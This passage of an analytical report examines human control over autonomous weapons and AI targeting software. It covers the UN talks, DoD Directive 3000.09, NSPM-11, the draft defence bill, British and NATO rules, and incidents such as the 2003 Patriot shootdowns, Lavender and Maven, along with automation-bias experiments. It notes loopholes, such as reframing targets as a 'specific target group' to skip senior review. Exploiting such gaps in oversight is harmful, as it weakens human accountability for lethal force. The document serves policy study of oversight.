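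The purpose of requiring human control and judgement is compliance with the law. As the philosophical accounts showed, this is only one of several reasons for wanting people in control, and it does little to address objections to autonomous weapons based on dignity. A state that could show lawful results with very little human involvement might also claim to have met the requirement.

The requirement that people can understand the weapon, which closely resembles the first part of the AutoPractices Project's definition of agency, is easier to check. A navy could ask its operators to predict what the weapon will do in situations they have not seen. It is still an open question whose understanding counts (the operator's, the commander's or the engineer's) and how accurate the predictions have to be.

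An earlier report by the same group, adopted by consensus in 2023, is more concrete on one point. It states that governments should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, limit the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. "Should" and "when necessary" weaken the duty, but an auditor could still look for each of these measures in a mission order.

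The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This characterisation determines which weapons the rest of the text applies to. It leaves out decision-support software, which does not engage targets. Because it joins the three functions with "and", it could also exclude a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself after a person has identified them.

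The draft is an unreliable guide to what states adopted, though. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the text was still not public two days after its adoption.

States also disagree about what the text they agreed to means. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that a year earlier they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey, home of the company that makes the Kargu-2, said it reads the final report's references to control and human judgment as creating no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian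 law, and as not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is hardly controversial, since few people want a sailor to steer each round fired from a ship's gun. The first matters more because, if it is right, the references add nothing that a lawyer could not already derive from distinction, proportionality and precautions.

### A mandate to write something

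The Group of Governmental Experts had recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what to do next. The conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the group a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states will wait until the drafting is done to decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

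Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that others would view it less favourably.

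Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind. At the preparatory meeting, Austria also warned that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law everyone claims to apply.

Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full, that it had seen no convincing case for more restrictions, and that such weapons have advantages that could reduce harm. It accepted that human control is an important way to ensure compliance, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.

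Russia and Austria therefore both endorse human control and disagree mainly about who decides what it consists of. The treaty's supporters seem to have the better argument, because if every state may choose its own form of control, it is hard to see how any state could fail to comply. But a treaty that needs every state's consent may end up worded as loosely as the present texts, though with more legal force. Supporters could instead go to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or write a treaty among themselves. In either case, the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

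For a commander, the mandate changes nothing before 2028. Even a binding protocol would then apply only to the states that consented to it.

### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* binds an institution that builds and uses these weapons, so its duties are much more specific. It is an internal order that civilian officials and armed forces within the department must follow, but the department can rewrite it, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it.

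The January 2023 version left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It sets out a procedure and allows any weapon that passes it.

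The most demanding part of that procedure is the senior review, in which top officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the forces receive the weapon, the group must approve it again, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

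At the first stage, the reviewers check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment. They also check that the weapon can complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input. They require a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. At the second stage, they require a completed legal review, test evidence, trained operators, and controls those operators can readily understand. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from what the reviewers approved.

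Much of this can be checked, including whether the signatures are on file. The limits on time and area are especially useful because they provide a measurable counterpart to "judgement". If a commander intends a munition to search a ten-kilometre square for an hour and it is still searching in the second hour, it has failed, however "appropriate" is interpreted.

Some weapons skip the senior review altogether:

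- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel (objects, as opposed to people);
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exemption added in 2023;
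- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

Under the first exemption, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or vessel must not select and engage new targets by itself if it loses its radio link, a condition that a test range could check in an afternoon.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define "urgent military need", and in a war almost any new weapon could seem urgent.

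The ship's gun from the earlier comparison is exempt from the review, provided that someone supervises it and it fires only at missiles. This seems right, since nearly every account of control accepted the gun. The radar-hunting munition normally needs both approvals, because nobody selects the particular radar or supervises the attack. But its makers might argue that "the air-defence radars in this valley" are a specific target group, and that a commander who names them has already selected the target. The munition would then count as semi-autonomous and skip the review, with no change to its software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* doubts that the present categories are precise enough when tested against different kinds of target group, and recommends tightening them.

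The directive requires no review of the approved target list. It covers weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets does not count as one. The officer's decisions must still comply with the law of war and his rules of engagement, but no senior official has to certify that the software gives him time to think.

This gap has become more serious as armed forces use more software of this kind. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes AI models helping US troops identify likely targets in the war with Iran. That use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. The senior review would not have examined those data.

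*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the AI-enabled "kill chain" (the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike) as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring at least some target lists under review. But a missile design stays fairly stable between the two approvals, whereas developers may update targeting software every week and staff may use it for many things besides attacks. To work for such software, a review would probably have to cover particular uses and be repeated. Still, it is odd that the rules focus mostly on the moment of engagement when so much of the decision now takes place before it.

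Outsiders cannot easily check even the reviews that do take place. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson would not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a weapon passed the review, was exempt or had a waiver. The 2023 revision created a working group to support the reviewers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), but this does not help outsiders check the reviews.

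The directive does not require a human operator to be "in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no operator once activated. A defence official described it differently to NOTUS, saying that, according to the directive, the forces have always kept a human operator "in the loop" when using such capabilities.

### The order to revise the directive

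On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending in July, and no revised text appears to have been published since, so the 2023 version remains the one to work from. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but this does not mean the change will be made public.

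The memorandum gives some idea of the direction of the update, which Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises as aiming to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. This is a fairly narrow kind of control, because a weapon that does exactly what its authorised commander orders would satisfy it even if the commander had given the order no thought. The memorandum is also largely about speed and supply. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that it restricts suppliers' freedom to disable or alter systems that the government relies on.

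Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Secretary of Defense a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing, or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, and that the existing text was meant to adapt to new technology.

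Horowitz is probably right that commanders don't want weapons that fail, but reliability is only part of what the directive protects. A munition can reliably hit whatever matches its profile in a place where no careful commander would have used it. The rules on design and senior review are what force someone to consider this beforehand. A revision could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but change the verb in that sentence, the list of exemptions, the officials who must sign, and the grounds for a waiver, so it would be useful to compare those four things with the 2023 text when a revision appears.

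### The defence bill

Congress could write some of these requirements into statute. A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its own directive, but changing a statute takes another act of Congress.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after the memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes the draft's two main provisions. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and the systems concerned would have to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona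 added a provision to keep authority over lethal force with people.

The committee's text takes its phrase on judgement from the directive but imposes a stronger duty. The directive requires a design that allows people to exercise judgement, while the committee's wording requires the department to ensure that they do. A console with a good display and a working abort switch could satisfy the directive even if the officer using it approves every name unread, but the department would then be in breach of the Senate text, at least on a natural reading. The addition of "employed" also extends the duty from the people who build the system to the people who use it.

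The draft also covers more than weapons. According to NOTUS, it would bar the armed forces from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rule on planning could cover the target list, which the directive leaves out. The draft would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports on incidents.

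The text does not explain what the required judgement consists of. This is a real weakness, because "ensure" sets a demanding standard for something nobody has defined. The department would probably write the definition itself, and might choose one that its current practice already meets. "Ultimate human responsibility" may be weaker still. Simpson and Müller's argument about Joseph Kony shows that a commander can bear responsibility for a strike she never considered, so the phrase ensures that someone can be blamed, but not that anyone thought about the strike.

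*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026 as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers often rewrite or drop a committee's provisions, so the Senate committee's June wording is evidence of what senators wanted but cannot be assumed to be in the final bill. The final bill creates duties only once both chambers have passed it and it has become law.

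### Britain and NATO

The British rules are broader and less specific about weapons. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence document of November 2024 on dependable AI, covers AI throughout British defence, including software that only gives advice. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow. Among other things, it requires the ministry's main organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. An auditor can ask for the officer's name and the assessment. JSP 936 has no equivalent of the American senior review, in which named officials separately approve the development and fielding of autonomous weapons.

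The general standard is less clear. The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, gives the wording in JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes the ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Oversight suggests someone who watches, control suggests someone who can direct or stop the system, and involvement could mean almost anything. The policy also allows control through either real-time supervision or operating limits set beforehand. The radar-hunting munition could therefore meet the standard, much as it does on Wood's account. Article 36 and the British government both use the phrase "meaningful human control", but would quite possibly disagree about whether a particular weapon is under such control.

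NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and revised the strategy that contains them in July 2024. They are political commitments by the allies, which no court or inspector enforces. The Cove quotes the relevant principle as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility". The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles also use the first phrase, but specify that personnel will exercise the judgement and care. NATO's version specifies that responsibility is human but doesn't say whose judgement is required, though the allies presumably meant human judgement.

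Other NATO principles are easier to apply. AI applications should have explicit, well-defined use cases, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Staff can check whether a written use case exists and whether the mission stayed within it. The deactivation principle is harder to satisfy and, taken literally, would be a problem for a munition that nobody can recall. An ally that wanted such a weapon would have to argue that a built-in time limit or a rule for breaking off the attack is enough.

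An armed force that must comply with several of these texts at once can start with the duties in the third column below, which do not depend on settling the terms in the fourth column.

| Text | Whom it binds, and how firmly | Duties someone could check | What stays undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Its parties, by treaty; not the United States | A legal review of each new weapon; steps taken to verify a target | "Feasible" precautions; "excessive" harm |
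| UN elements (September 2026) | Nobody yet; basis for an instrument that states may complete by 2028 | Whether people can predict the weapon's effects in different circumstances | How much control, by whom and when |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US Department of Defense, by internal order; the Deputy Secretary can waive senior review | Two sets of approvals; legal reviews; limits on time and area; no new targets after a lost link | "Appropriate" judgement; "specific target groups"; "urgent" need |
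| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | The Secretary of Defense, by presidential order | An update within 90 days; a review each year | Which safeguards the update must keep |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill (June 2026) | Nobody as a draft; the US Department of Defense if enacted | Whether personnel exercised judgement in planning an attack, once someone has set a measure | "Appropriate" judgement; "ultimate" responsibility |
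| JSP 936 (2024) | British defence staff, by internal directive | A named senior officer for AI; an ethical risk assessment | "Appropriate" oversight |
| NATO principles (2021) | The allies, as a political commitment | A written use case; a means of disengaging or deactivating the system | Whose judgement, and how much |

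## How human supervision fails in practice

US policy exempts some defensive weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. This is justified only to the extent that the supervision works. Air defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades, and their record can be used to check this. The record for software that recommends targets is shorter and much more disputed.

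### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The three minutes given in The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities* cover the whole interval from the system's classification of the aircraft to its destruction.

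The British board of inquiry listed many contributing factors, most of which were in place before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification system had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

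The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But nothing on the screen or in their training gave them a reason to wait. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement. An audit that checked only whether the crew had followed the rules would therefore have passed them.

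Commanders then tried to get a second look before anything fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could leave until someone brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the shootdowns. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18, and the missile killed the pilot.

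No missile launched until a human gave an order, as the new procedure required, but the director either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. With so few engagements, the percentage is a poor guide to how often such errors would happen in another war. Patriot also did much of what the Army wanted. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth.

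Hawley traces the failures to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army overconfident in the automatic mode. The Army then cut the crews' training and experience level. Hawley warned against relying on that mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He was a participant and has some interest in having been right, but Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* notes that the Defense Science Board backed the laboratory's recommendations on operator control and crew proficiency. The article identifies the main human shortfall as "loss of effective control", meaning that the system had replaced the operators as the ultimate decision-maker.

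A general at the Army's air defence centre described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and an operator who has only been monitoring needs time to work out what is going on before stepping in. Hawley doubts that even good training fully solves this. After 2003 the Army taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but by his account training did not get much longer, and crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events did not go as expected. Automated air defences were already required to be under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and he writes that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

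### Other air defence failures

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. Besides Patriot, these were the American Aegis, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988; a Russian-made Buk, which destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014; and an Iranian Tor-M1, which hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

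The Tor-M1 crew had about ten seconds to interpret their radar data. Iran was expecting an American attack, and the crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian commander, the operator tried to get authorisation from superiors but could not reach them. The launcher that hit Flight 17 was operating without the command vehicle and main radar that normally accompany it, so its crew probably knew little about a target beyond its height and speed.

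The Aegis case is different because better information was available on board. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and its captain had about four minutes to decide. Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain, who did not know of the change, heard that the approaching aircraft was descending. According to the Pentagon's investigation, the ship's system showed the airliner climbing, but the officer who should have checked did not. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

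A confusing display and the stress of the gunboat fight explain the Vincennes crew's mistake at least as well as distrust of the machine, although people often cite the case as one of too little trust. The crew disregarded a correct altitude reading, but they do not seem to have overruled a correct identification. The Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts report it, found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement, although some writers state that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner.

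Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left operators with a minimal but impossibly complex role. Operators have little to do until something goes wrong, and must then understand both the situation and the software within seconds. Armed forces have kept adding automation anyway, and Bode and Watts believe this has quietly set a low standard for acceptable human control.

This account is persuasive about what can go wrong, but four disasters cannot show how often supervision works, because when an operator correctly stops an engagement there is no disaster to study. Some of the cases also support the argument better than others. Outsiders do not know for certain which mode the Buk and the Tor-M1 were in, and Iran's claim that the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests that the Tor-M1 was under manual control. Automation was clearly central to the Patriot shootdowns, but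 the lack of an air picture may have mattered more in the Buk and Tor-M1 cases.

### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known claim about supervising a decision-support system concerns Lavender, an Israeli database that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

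The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, whose experiment is described below, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds, including the 20-second figure, were probably incorrect. Drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation of December 2024, they attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

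These accounts do not settle what happened. The officers were anonymous, and one man's estimate of his own working speed may not hold for other units or other months. The army's reply describes what its procedure requires, which may differ from what analysts did in practice. Records of when each name appeared on a screen and when someone approved it would settle the question, but the army has not published any.

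The dispute over how long it took to check each target can also distract from what the check could achieve. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a fighter's phone has passed to his wife or sister. But an officer could repeat that check for ten minutes and still miss a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a fighter. If Kahn and her colleagues are right, the most important decision came earlier, when a commander set how confident the software had to be before a name reached an officer.

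### AI targeting in the Iran war

The outline of American practice in the 2026 war with Iran is better established. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, and US forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the targeting performance of a 2003 cell that needed more than 2,000. These figures do not show whether the targets were correct or how long anyone considered each one.

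In the mistaken strike on the girls' school, the US data were reportedly out of date. This does not show that Maven proposed the target or that an officer approved it too quickly, because an old database entry can also mislead staff working from paper maps. A faster process gives people less chance to notice that an entry is old, but an investigation with access to the targeting file would have to determine whether that happened here.

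Commentators have also linked AI to the loss of three American F-15s, which Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down in early March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared within the week, after both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but before either had explained it. Many suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. The article offers no evidence that automation caused the shootdowns, despite the striking resemblance to 2003.

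### Experiments on bad advice

Experiments can measure failure rates, which incidents cannot provide, but only for artificial tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then judged ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After most answers, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, identified the aircraft, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The study randomised whether the advice was right.

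People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The 16% estimate rests on few people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 respondents answered both AI quiz questions correctly. Some of the advice was also good, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

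Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. This suggests that teaching crews to recognise aircraft may protect them from over-relying on AI about as well as teaching them about AI does.

A later experiment found that the public and military personnel differ on such a task, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

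The clearest comparison comes from the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft by eye. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in it. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

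About one wrong recommendation in twelve still changed a cadet's answer, even though the cadet could have seen that it was wrong. The reason the public did worse is less clear. During practice, the public got 52% right on a choice between two options, close to guessing, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to an answer. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from that of the kind of person who goes there.

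Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such a label would be sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomised the two separately. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003, when the claim was too favourable.

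The study provides much less evidence about excessive distrust. It reports "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's. But these figures seem to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, the figures do not show that nearly half the participants distrusted good advice.

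West Point cadets are closer to military operators than the general public is, but they are still students. They took a twelve-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, with no fatigue and no lives at stake. They judged single aircraft and did not have to monitor a screen for hours to catch what the system had missed. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which indicates that little research has been done.

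A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisors worse at catching its remaining errors.

### Six failures and their signs

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. The same division is useful for supervision in general, because the person at the console often has the least power to fix what is wrong. The incidents and experiments show six different failures, each with a sign that an observer could look for.

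| Failure | Where it has appeared | Sign an observer could detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little time | The Tor-M1 crew's ten seconds | Decisions come faster than anyone could complete the required checks |
| Too little information | The Patriot crew without the wider air picture | Operators know nothing about the target except what the system shows them |
| Excessive trust | Patriot training before 2003 | Approvals continue at the same rate when the system's advice gets worse |
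| Excessive distrust | Perhaps the altitude reading on the Vincennes | Operators reject correct outputs about as often as wrong ones |
| Lost skill | Patriot crews after the cuts of the 1990s | Performance drops sharply when an exercise goes off script or the software is off |
| Approval after the real choice | Lavender, if commanders' confidence levels decided who was on the list | The number of approved targets follows the software's settings, whoever is on duty |

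Different failures of supervision can look the same from outside. Suppose a targeting staff approves 98 of every 100 names, spending twenty seconds on each. They may trust the software too much, have no time to do anything else, or have nothing to check the names against. The 98 names may also be correct. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right from the approval rate alone, but can test them, for example by slipping known errors into an exercise and then giving the staff more time. If the staff catch errors they missed before, time was the problem. If they still miss them, the observer can add an independent source of information and see whether anyone uses it.

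Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A slower tempo or a larger staff helps people who are short of time. It would have helped less in the F-18 case, because the tactical director's main problem was that he misunderstood what his order would do. Warning operators that the machine makes mistakes may reduce excessive trust, but if the warning is too general, they may start ignoring good advice as well.

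The hardest failure to see from the console is when an officer approves names after the real choice has been made, because the officer may work carefully and still have little influence. An observer would have to find out who set the confidence threshold that produced the list, and whether anyone reconsiders that threshold when officers keep rejecting names.

### When automation prevents mistakes

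People also kill the wrong targets when no software is involved. The US research organisation CNA (2018) found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch whom he had mistaken for a fighter, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children. In major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties.

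These figures are good evidence against assuming that a human decision to fire is safe, but they do not show that a machine would have done better. A classifier might also confuse a sickle with a weapon, and the figures give the causes of casualties but not how many correct decisions people made in the same period. A fair comparison would test people alone, software alone and both together on the same difficult scenes.

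The case for automation is stronger where speed decides the outcome. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a task where a human in the loop can make things worse. Hawley criticises Patriot but agrees that defending against a large ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation. Operators who insisted on controlling each engagement would be overwhelmed.

Extra time does not guarantee a good human decision either. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark observed an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The fighter then fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first, and a year later the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

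The response to the Patriot shootdowns created the opposite risk, that batteries would fail to stop real missiles. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical. Patriot launched no more missiles in the campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley considers it lucky that there were no further ballistic missiles to stop.

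## Turning the principle into requirements

The Air Force's order that Patriot batteries get approval for each engagement was clear enough for anyone to check, but it was a bad rule against ballistic missiles. The standard already in force, "positive human control", was unobjectionable, but nobody could tell when a crew had broken it.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, uses the engineering definition of "requirement", which helps to avoid both faults. A requirement in this sense is a statement about a product or process that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product or process to be acceptable. The Air Force's order was unambiguous and testable but hardly necessary for acceptable air defence, while "positive human control" may well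 have been necessary but was ambiguous and untestable.

Getting from the principle to a requirement takes six steps:

1. Name the decision.
2. Name the people who shape it.
3. State what each of them must understand, decide and be able to change.
4. Write that as a requirement.
5. Choose a measure.
6. Name the evidence that would show failure.

Several research groups have published methods that help with some of these steps. What they offer is easiest to see in a worked case.

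### The review cell: a hypothetical

A headquarters has software that searches drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals for rocket launchers, ammunition stores and command posts. It nominates 60 possible targets an hour. Four reviewers pass or reject each nomination, and a commander decides whether to attack the targets they pass. The headquarters' policy requires ten minutes of review for each nomination and requires the reviewers to detect at least 90% of wrong nominations. A nomination is wrong if the software has mislabelled the object, for example by labelling a grain store as an ammunition store.

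A correctly nominated target may still be unlawful to attack, for example when an ammunition store stands next to a full school. The commander has to weigh the danger to the school, which neither figure in the policy covers.

The two figures are much better requirements than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but they are incomplete. The policy does not specify what reviewers must do in the ten minutes, or whether the 90% refers to obvious mistakes or to ones that would fool an expert. A cell could also meet the 90% requirement by rejecting every nomination. Four people can complete only 24 ten-minute reviews an hour, so the policy also needs a rule for the nominations they never reach.

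### Naming the decision and the people behind it

"The decision to strike" is too broad to write a requirement for, because several people each make part of it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, offers a way to break it down by looking for moral decisions. It defines these as decisions that affect human values such as life, safety or privacy, directly or indirectly. Holding back and passing the matter to someone else both count.

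On this definition the review cell involves at least five moral decisions:

- what kinds of object the software looks for;
- how confident it must be before it nominates one;
- whether a nomination passes;
- whether to attack;
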